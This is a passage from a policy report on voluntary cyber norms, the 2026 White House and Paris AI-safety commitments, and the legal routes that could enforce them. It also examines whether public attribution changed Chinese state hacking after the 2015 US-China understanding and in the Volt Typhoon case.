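Russia argues that voluntary norms create no responsibility, and that the strongest cyber powers can interpret existing law to suit themselves and accuse others without proof. It says a treaty would give all states the same written obligations, protect their sovereignty and require accusers to support their claims with evidence. Some of these concerns extend beyond Russia's allies. India, which EU Cyber Direct describes as a "bridge builder" between the two camps, has argued that voluntary norms do not necessarily make states' behaviour more predictable.

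Western governments reply that international law already applies to cyber operations, as the UN experts agreed in 2013, and that a new treaty might weaken or reopen what states have accepted. They doubt that anyone could verify compliance, because states can hide malware far more easily than missiles. They also object to Russia's idea of "information security", which covers content as well as computers and could give governments an excuse for censorship. And they accuse Russia of breaking the norms it has endorsed.

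The one real difference a treaty would make is that a breach would be an internationally wrongful act, so a victim state could take countermeasures over conduct that now only violates a norm. But the victim would still have to trace the attack to the state responsible, so a state that relies on proxies and denials could sign the treaty and continue much as before.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime suggests how long a treaty might take. The General Assembly started the process with a Russian-sponsored resolution in December 2019, adopted the text in December 2024 and opened it for signature in October 2025. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. By contrast, the experts who drafted the 11 norms needed only a year. The convention requires governments to outlaw various crimes and help one another collect evidence, but it does not regulate their own intelligence services.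 An agreement that restricted those services would presumably be harder to reach.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the short "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Reports from December name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

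Trump called the accord "morally binding". As Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks, who was not a signatory, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

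The accord contained four promises but no dates. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took over the follow-up. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

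| Promise in the accord | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards have to be |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | How much authority the team needs |
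| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor has to finish |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Whether missing the date would break the promise |

The deadlines make the accord much easier to judge. Before December, a company with no auditor could say it was still looking for one, but from 1 January 2027, a signatory without an auditor has missed the deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

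But it is easier to verify that a company has hired an auditor than that the audit is good. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who sees very little, and the accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's own board. Reports also differ on the last deadline. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says the committees must meet by the end of January, whereas Stan's account of the White House statement says the companies only "aim" to do so. The News International adds that the accord does not make clear what happens to a company that fails to comply.

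The accord also undercuts one argument for self-policing. If outsiders could not assess these models at all, the third promise would be pointless.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, after a meeting President Macron hosted. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

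Published lists of its signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine of each, and its list deserves more weight because it is an official record. The nine countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

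Unlike the White House accord, the Paris Call commits governments as well as companies. Governments promise, for example, to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns. Some of the companies' promises are also fairly firm, such as those to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models and to build mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training. Many of the other promises have qualifications that would make a breach hard to prove.

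| Subject | Qualifying words | How a signatory could defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Evaluation was not appropriate in this case, or the company's existing practice was enough |
| Publishing test results | "non-sensitive findings" | The results were sensitive |
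| Compliance with safety standards | "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | The national authorities had no such standard |
| Internal governance | "working on a clear governance structure" | The work was still under way |
| Sharing information about serious incidents | "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" | The company recognised the value but had not promised to report this incident |
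| International cooperation on incidents | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | The signatories explored it and decided against it |

The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it has no shared limits on risk. Judging by the table, penalties alone would probably not help much, because the Paris Call would need new wording as well as a court to become enforceable. A judge deciding whether a company had supported outside evaluation "where appropriate", for example, would first have to decide what was appropriate, and the text offers almost no guidance.

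The text's vagueness serves a purpose, since a stricter text might have attracted fewer signatories. Governments as different as Bahrain and Norway signed it, as did companies that sell closed models and companies that give theirs away. The signatories also agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", so the companies among them have at least accepted regulation in principle.

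### How a voluntary promise acquires legal force

States can bind themselves with a public statement. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had a legal duty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its leaders had publicly said it would stop and had meant to be bound. Governments have kept the cyber norms from binding them in this way by calling the norms "voluntary" and "non-binding". The norms could still become customary law if states consistently followed them and came to believe they were legally required to. Governments still disagree about whether even due diligence has become customary law.

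Companies have less control over the effect of their promises, because they make them in countries that already have laws against lying to customers, investors and governments. Some newer laws also require AI developers to make and keep safety promises. The following table lists the main legal routes to enforcement as of early December 2026.

| Route | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
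|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer-protection law | Not to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general under state law | Usually an order for a first deception; then up to $53,088 for each violation of the order (2025 rate) | In force |
| US securities law | Not to mislead investors about an important fact | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Justice Department, investors | Criminal fine of up to $25 million for a company; no fixed limit on investors' damages | In force |
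| US government contracts | To fulfil the contract and not to claim payment falsely | The agency, the Justice Department, whistleblowers | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim | In force |
| California's SB 53 | To publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
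| New York's RAISE Act | To publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours | New York's Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | To assess and reduce the most serious risks of the most capable models and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

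**Deceptive claims.** The White House accord's promise to hire an auditor is not binding. But suppose a signatory announces that it has hired an independent auditor, who found that its controls work. If this factual claim is false and likely to influence customers, the FTC can treat it as deception and demand the company's documents. The case would normally end with an order to stop making the claim, often with years of outside checks. If the company then violates the order, the FTC can seek a penalty for each violation.

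Facebook went through these steps. In 2011 the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company accepted an order. The FTC later found that it had violated the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The FTC's AI cases in 2024 mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. A Texas case that year was more closely related to safety. The state's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records, over the company's claims about how rarely the system made serious errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

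The FTC's position under the accord is awkward. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball notes, left out the FTC. Five days later he made the FTC's chairman one of the task force's leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An official who helps the companies carry out their promises will learn more about them than an outsider would, but may be reluctant to prosecute them.

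Under securities law, a company that raises money from investors may not mislead them about facts that matter to the investment. In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A false claim about safety controls could break the same rules if it would have mattered to investors.

Vague promises are weak grounds for such a case. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the insurer Cigna because its statements about its commitment to integrity were too general for investors to rely on. Companies also protect themselves with warnings. In the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of unpredictable legal claims, according to Reuters reports cited by both Basu and Duball. Investors who have read those warnings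 will find it harder to argue that the company hid the danger.

A government can write a voluntary promise into a contract when it buys an AI system. The agency can then refuse to pay, end the contract or claim damages if the company breaks the promise. If a company knowingly asks for payment while hiding that it has ignored an important term, the False Claims Act also applies. Whistleblowers can sue under that law on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, which gives employees a reason to reveal what outsiders cannot see. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a whistleblower's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. This route works only if the government wants the term in the contract and the company wants the government's business.

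**State laws.** California's SB 53 comes closest to making a company's own promises legally binding. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must then follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about whether they do.

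The company still writes the framework, so it can choose weak commitments and weaken them later. But if it makes an important change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This only partly addresses the complaint that companies rewrite their promises.

Whether a company has broken the law can depend on how it worded its own framework. In an early accusation, in February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied, because the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Only the Attorney General, not a watchdog group, can seek penalties under the law.

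People who are harmed may have other legal claims. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The suit relies on California's law against computer intrusion, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that OpenAI broke a safety promise.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and lowered its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

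**The EU code of practice.** In Europe, the AI Act imposes legal duties, but companies can choose how to meet them. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, tells developers of the most capable models how to assess risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. It also requires outside evaluation, with limited exceptions, whereas the Paris Call says only "where appropriate". Signing and following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and prove this another way.

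The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. A contested investigation would normally take longer than the four months since then.

The European penalties are much larger than the American ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. The maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which such a company takes in about every ten minutes. In the example of the two rivals, a fine that small would hardly affect the decision to skip a month of testing. State laws may still influence companies by forcing them to disclose problems, because customers, investors and other regulators can then react.

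### Bills before Congress

A federal law could replace some of this patchwork, but Trump opposes one, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

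The proposals differ in how much they would leave to the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Trahan has argued strongly for enforceable rules, but her revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would still depend on what the companies promise.

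## Does public blame change what states do?

Publicly naming the culprit is the easiest lawful response for a victim state, and sometimes the only one it makes. Supporters of public attribution expect it to work as a sanction by itself, because governments care about their reputation and dislike having their operations exposed. If they are right, a state should do less of whatever others have blamed it for. The best opportunity to test this came in 2015, when China promised to stop one kind of hacking after years of American accusations.

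### The US–China understanding of 2015

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the understanding at the White House on 25 September 2015. Under its central clause, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Goldsmith and Williams, 2018, *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*). They also agreed to hold a high-level dialogue twice a year to review how promptly each government answered the other's requests for help with investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

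The words about intent make a breach hard to prove. Either government could still steal military plans or diplomatic cables without breaking the promise, so an accuser has to show that the thief meant to help a company. Xi described the promise more broadly at the press conference. In the interpreter's English in the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", with no condition about purpose.

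American pressure had been growing for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told American business leaders that the planned measures would show China he was more than "mildly upset". NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage* reported that even after the announcement he asked "are words followed by actions?" and made clear that he was still prepared to impose sanctions.

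China therefore made its promise under threat of a penalty. The episode can be evidence of what blame achieves when a government backs it with a threat, but it is much weaker evidence of what blame achieves alone.

### FireEye's count

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, published *Redline Drawn*, a count of Chinese break-ins before and after the promise. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. It counted 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations elsewhere.

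According to an analysis in Lawfare, FireEye's chart shows 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story carried by Fortune, reported a 90% fall in two years and said China appeared to be keeping its pledge. The number of active groups also fell. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 groups in 2013 but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

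The timing of the decline does not fit the promise, though. Break-ins began falling in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. They fell further shortly before Xi's visit, a drop FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye's monthly chart must count a long break-in once for every month it lasted, because five months at 60 break-ins would make 300, more than FireEye found in the whole period. Some of the fall could therefore have come from victims removing intruders sooner.

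A natural experiment also needs a comparison group. If American pressure caused the decline, Chinese hacking should have fallen further in the United States than in countries that had made no threats. FireEye reports a decline across the United States and 25 other countries but combines them in one chart, so readers cannot compare the United States with the others.

Break-ins continued after September 2015, and FireEye describes ten cases or clusters of cases. It does not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of them, although in two the intruders seemed to be preparing to remove files. Some of the files concerned navigation software, which is useful to air forces as well as companies. FireEye acknowledges that it often cannot tell commercial theft from security espionage without knowing who ends up using the data, so nobody could say from its count whether China had broken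 the promise. Segal (2016) makes the same objection in *Cyber Week in Review*. He argues that proving the deal worked or failed would require evidence about whether Chinese companies were benefiting, and that fewer break-ins "wouldn't cut it".

### Rival explanations for the fall

FireEye credits American pressure, Xi's domestic reforms and the public exposure of Chinese operations. It has a stake in the exposure explanation because Mandiant published the best-known exposure. Segal adds that Chinese hackers may have become better at hiding or more selective about targets, or the targets may have improved their defences. Goldsmith and Williams give most weight to concealment and to Xi's campaign against officials who hacked for private gain.

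| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | The decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictment | The sanctions order came almost a year after the decline began |
| Xi's reforms | Xi was already punishing officials who misused state resources, and took charge of a central cyber policy group in February 2014 | The main military reorganisation came on 31 December 2015, when most of the fall was over |
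| Better concealment | One group replaced its tools with stealthier ones after a report exposed them in late 2014 | Another group kept the same tools and servers for two years, and FireEye saw no coordinated change of methods |
| Choosier targeting or better defences | FireEye found the remaining activity more focused | Its count cannot separate these from a change of policy |
| A change of agency | The Washington Post reported in November 2015 that commercial hacking was moving from the army to a civilian agency | This would explain a pause better than a lasting fall |

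The last explanation comes from reporting cited in *Attribution by Indictment*, and it fits what happened later. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while the hackers charged in December 2018 had worked with the Ministry of State Security, according to the indictment. American blame may have helped shift the theft from the army to the ministry.

A calculation shows how far concealment would have to lower the detection rate to account for the decline. The number of break-ins a company counts is the actual number multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese groups broke into 100 networks before the decline and FireEye detected 60 of them, or 60%. After a 90% fall in its count, it detects six. The table gives the detection rate that would produce a count of six for different actual numbers of break-ins.

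| Actual break-ins after the decline | Share FireEye would have to detect |
|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 6% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 10 | 60% (no change) |

Concealment could account for the whole fall only if FireEye had lost nine-tenths of its ability to detect these groups within about two years, which seems unlikely given that some of them had not even changed their tools. But a moderate loss of visibility would be enough to make an 80% fall look like a 90% fall.

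The explanations may also have worked together. Goldsmith argued in 2016 that American attribution helped Xi centralise power and fight corruption. If Xi learned from the accusations which officers were selling their skills on the side, blame changed China's behaviour mainly by informing him rather than by shaming the state.

### Renewed theft

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China was still breaking into American companies to steal commercial secrets. Asia Times quotes its finding that the practice had continued for "more than a decade". In a November update, reported in FreightWaves' *USTR*, the office said the theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March.

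USTR was not a neutral judge, since it used these findings to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, but criminal cases support them. According to Goldsmith and Williams, several incidents in the American indictments of 2017 and 2018 took place after Xi's promise. Their other example, the theft of guest records from the hotel company Marriott, is weaker because travellers' passport details are useful mainly to a spy agency, and the promise did not cover ordinary spying.

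The American response was mild at first. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that in July 2018 the State Department said only that it was monitoring China's adherence to its commitment and might seek further dialogue. In December the administration considered financial sanctions alongside a new indictment, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked the sanctions to protect trade talks. Goldsmith and Williams note that the United States had by then imposed cyber sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Russia, but had not imposed them on China for commercial theft.

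James A. Lewis's assessment changed in the same way. In November 2015 he said the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China". By 2024 he thought public attribution had no effect, because the attackers "know you're not going to do anything" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work. Will Anything*, 2024). He may have been right both times, since Chinese officials had reason in 2015 to expect sanctions within weeks, and after three years without any, they had reason to doubt that sanctions would come.

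The trade war may also explain the change. Once the United States had imposed tariffs, partly over such theft, China had less to lose by breaking the promise. Goldsmith and Williams add that the increase reported in 2018 could reflect better detection. On balance, the case suggests that blame backed by a credible threat can reduce conspicuous theft for a few years, but it gives little reason to expect the same from blame alone.

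### Indictments without arrests

Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, collected the US criminal cases since 2014 that alleged or suggested that a foreign state was behind a cyber or influence operation. They found 24 cases against 93 people. Seven cases concerned Chinese hackers, seven concerned Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Only 6% of the accused, five or six people, had been arrested.

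Hinck and Maurer say the effect on the states themselves is unclear. Russia dismissed the charges against its spies, and China continued to steal. Brookings published *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers* after charges over the theft of data from a credit-reporting company. It calls the indictments "hopelessly anemic" and reports no meaningful fall in Chinese theft.

Prosecutors also have aims other than deterrence. In March 2016 the Justice Department charged a group of Iranians over attacks on American banks, largely because the banks were demanding public action. An indictment can also help to settle disputes about who was responsible. It lets the authorities seize web domains and accounts, and its technical details help other targets to recognise the same attackers. Hinck and Maurer argue for "persistent enforcement" mostly because it disrupts attackers in these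 ways. FireEye's example of the group that had to replace its exposed tools suggests that publicity can force an attacker to spend time and money even if it feels no shame.

Goldsmith and Williams object that an indictment without further action is worse than silence, because it shows every other government that the United States has suffered a serious loss and will do little about it. *The blame game* similarly predicts that a victim looks weak when it accuses an attacker it cannot hurt. Goldsmith and Williams's argument is plausible, but they offer no evidence that other states attacked more because of the indictments. They also accept that secret operations or trade measures might be having an effect that the public cannot see.

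These 24 cases have no obvious comparison group. Prosecutors chose them partly because the evidence was good enough for a court, and hackers they could not identify may have behaved differently.

### What the datasets leave out

With larger collections of incidents, researchers don't have to rely on a few famous cases. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* reports that someone eventually attributes the vast majority of the incidents it records, usually within four months of the start, although some attributions take 50 months or longer.

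This can be reconciled with the finding by Kuehn and colleagues that governments publicly attribute very few incidents, because EuRepoC also counts reports by security companies, leaks to journalists and claims of responsibility by the hackers themselves. For example, a ransomware gang's claim on its website counts as an attribution even if no government has blamed anyone. Among attributions from democracies, official statements are the second most common type, far behind technical reports.

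Official statements come from a few countries. The study by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared 164 of them, 109 from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and six from Japan. Joint statements are rarer. *Re-ordering accountability* identifies 20 cases between 2015 and 2025 in which two or more states named the same actor. These were national statements timed to coincide, endorsements by an alliance, joint technical advisories, or packages that combined blame with other measures. Twenty cases are too few to estimate reliably whether joint blame works better than blame by one country, especially as coalitions presumably form over the worst attacks.

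EuRepoC also finds that attribution is getting faster, but part of this trend may be due to missing data. The dataset can so far include only those incidents from 2025 that were attributed within two years. Incidents that will take longer to attribute are not yet in the average, so it understates how long attribution takes for recent incidents.

A deeper problem is that these datasets include only operations that somebody has detected and made public. SWP (2024), a German research institute, observes that sabotage may attract more attributions than other operations because its effects are visible. A quiet theft may never appear in the data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* warns that frequently blaming the same states also gives a government's own public a distorted picture of cyber conflict. American agencies and companies do most of the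 attributing, and they have little reason to publish American operations.

These gaps can make blame look more effective than it is, or less:

- An attacker that responds to blame by hiding better disappears from the data, which looks like restraint.
- Analysts who have just named a group look harder for it and find more of its work, which looks like defiance.
- Governments tend to speak out after an unusually bad period. If a group averages ten break-ins a month and its victim names it after a month with 20, the number will probably fall the next month even if the group ignores the accusation.

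A better study would use the same sensors to follow groups that governments had publicly blamed and similar groups that they had identified but not named. Sealed indictments might provide the comparison, because prosecutors sometimes file charges secretly in the hope of an arrest and publish them later. If a group's activity stayed level while the charges were secret and fell after they became public, publicity would be a likelier cause than the general state of relations between the two countries. Even then, officials may time the publication for political reasons.

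### Volt Typhoon: blame, denial and counter-accusation

Public blame should work best against attacks on critical infrastructure, because every UN member has endorsed a norm against damaging it. In May 2023, Microsoft and security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand exposed a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. The group had been breaking into American infrastructure organisations, including some in Guam, since 2021. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as disinformation and called the United States an "empire of hacking".

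The group carried on. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malware from hundreds of American routers that the hackers were using to disguise their traffic. In February 2024 the five countries' agencies reported in another advisory that the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept their access to some victims for at least five years.

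China first denied the accusations about Volt Typhoon, then made its own. Between April and October 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports that linked the evidence to a ransomware gang and accused American agencies of inventing a Chinese culprit, partly to win money from Congress. In August, the American network company Lumen reported with moderate confidence that Volt Typhoon had exploited a previously unknown flaw in network-management software in June, a year after the first joint accusation.

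Publicity did not stop the hackers, though it probably made their work harder because defenders learned from the advisories what to look for. The accusers blamed China for preparing to cause damage that norm (f) forbids, but the hackers had not clearly broken the norm, since they had only gained access that they might use later.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. Americans who were there took the remarks as a warning about US support for Taiwan. If they were right, public blame was a poor sanction and may even have served China's purpose, because access to a rival's water supply can intimidate the rival only if the rival knows about it.

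China and the United States have long had arguments of this kind. When Mandiant published its report on the Chinese army in 2013, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying later that year gave China a better answer, and in May 2014 a Chinese state-run newspaper cited them as proof of American "hypocrisy and arrogance". RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* finds that naming and shaming of the United States has become more frequent and assertive in the past few years.

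In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), American and Chinese researchers look for ways to reduce those tensions. Scott Collard, an American naval officer, argues in one chapter that American attributions vary so much in timing, wording and consequences that they can look politically motivated to the accused. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their ships and aircraft repeatedly harassed one another. The two sides agreed to give notice of dangerous activities, settle complaints through naval attachés and meet once a year. This let a government admit a captain's mistake in private without losing face.

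The comparison works best for accidents and for subordinates who exceed their orders. A naval ship that sails too close is usually visible and flies a flag, and neither side gains much from a collision. Volt Typhoon's access was secret, apparently deliberate and valuable to China, so China would probably have answered a private complaint with the same denial. At the Geneva meeting, though, Chinese officials apparently said more than their government had said in public.

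### Which audiences believe an accusation

Blame can damage a state's reputation only if people believe it. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, published in 2024, tested how certain Americans need to be about the culprit before they support a response. The 2,025 participants chose between hypothetical cases that differed in details such as the suspect and the certainty of the attribution. Less certainty reduced support for economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. But when the evidence was uncertain, people relied on their existing opinions of the suspected country, and they gave friendly countries more benefit of the doubt than they gave rivals.

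The accuser's identity may also matter. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, used two survey experiments to test whether endorsements from party politicians, intelligence agencies or independent organisations affected Americans' confidence in an attribution and their support for retribution. They found signs of political polarisation, especially in how people saw the threat from Russia.

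These results help explain why a government can accuse a known enemy on thin evidence and still convince much of its own public. They are weaker evidence of whether blame works as a sanction, because all the participants were American. China presumably cares more about opinion in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil, which trade with both China and the United States and have no strong reason to trust American intelligence. An experiment there could vary the source of the accusation (Washington, a regional neighbour or an independent body) and whether it included technical evidence. If neither made a difference, proposals for an international attribution body would lose much of their appeal.

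Governments also limit what an accusation can achieve when they word it vaguely. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that Japan's foreign ministry had never named a specific foreign agency, mentioning only the country or hackers acting for its government. American indictments and sanctions, by contrast, have named individual army and intelligence units. A vague statement does less damage to diplomatic relations but gives other governments less to check.

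### Can blame build a norm without deterring anyone?

Some researchers think public blame should be judged by whether it builds norms rather than by whether it deters attackers. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that repeated accusations can gradually create a common practice of condemning certain acts. *Cyberwarfare norms and the attribution imperative* (2024) calls the results "norms on the ground" and predicts that they will matter more while UN talks make little progress. On this view, other governments can learn what they should object to from an accusation even if the attacker ignores it.

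Martha Finnemore, a political scientist writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2017, defines a norm as an expectation that a group shares about how its members should behave. One government therefore cannot create a norm by announcing it. American complaints about commercial espionage did not establish one, and a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 members accepted the rule. But habit can also produce norms, so governments object even to conduct they cannot stop, because others may take silence as a sign that the conduct is acceptable. Finnemore sees the 2014 US indictment of Chinese military officers partly as an attempt to prevent that.

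Goldsmith and Williams reply that the norm "simply does not exist", because theft continues with little penalty. This goes too far, since people can share an expectation and still break it. But the supporters' argument is hard to disprove if every accusation counts as progress, whatever happens next. It also depends on the accusers agreeing on what they are condemning. Paulus, Rupp and Herpig (2025), in *The Cyber Normative Power of the Factual*, examined the same 164 official attributions as a form of state practice and found some convergence but also significant variation.

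The 2022 attack on Albania illustrates the difficulty. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government services that July, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations in September. The United States supported the accusation and sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. The same month, hackers attacked Albanian government systems again. The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, judged that this was probably retaliation for the public blame and the diplomatic break. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* treats the case as an example of governments signalling disapproval together, though those that joined in were mostly Albania's allies.

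Evidence of a norm would be stronger if it came from governments that had something to lose by upholding it. A state might condemn an attack by an ally, or a previously neutral state might cite norm (f) against an important trading partner. Accusers could also show that they follow the rule themselves. ICT4Peace has asked governments with offensive cyber capabilities to confirm publicly that they will respect norm (f) in all their operations, in war as well as in peace. A government that cancelled a useful operation because of this promise would be treating the norm as a real constraint, although outsiders might learn of the decision only decades later from archives.

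Denials are weak evidence that a state accepts a rule, because governments also deny ordinary spying, which no cyber norm forbids. When China denies breaking into American water systems instead of claiming that such break-ins are acceptable, it might accept the rule against them, but the denial alone doesn't show that it does.

The most convincing test would be whether states changed their behaviour, provided that researchers compared similar operations. If accusations against commercial theft built a norm, Chinese theft of trade secrets should have fallen more after 2015 than Chinese theft of government secrets, as measured by the same company with the same sensors. General improvements in concealment would affect both kinds of theft, so a larger fall in trade-secret theft would suggest that the norm had an effect. FireEye's count combined attacks on public and private organisations. Separating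 them would help, but analysts would still have to decide whether some thefts, such as those of navigation software, served commercial or military purposes.

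## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Governments can ignore public blame partly because they can deny involvement. An AI company can't deny involvement, because its name is on both the promise and the product. It also depends on customers, investors and staff who may care whether it keeps its word. If reputation can enforce voluntary commitments at all, it should do so for AI companies. Most of the evidence concerns the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

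### The White House commitments of 2023

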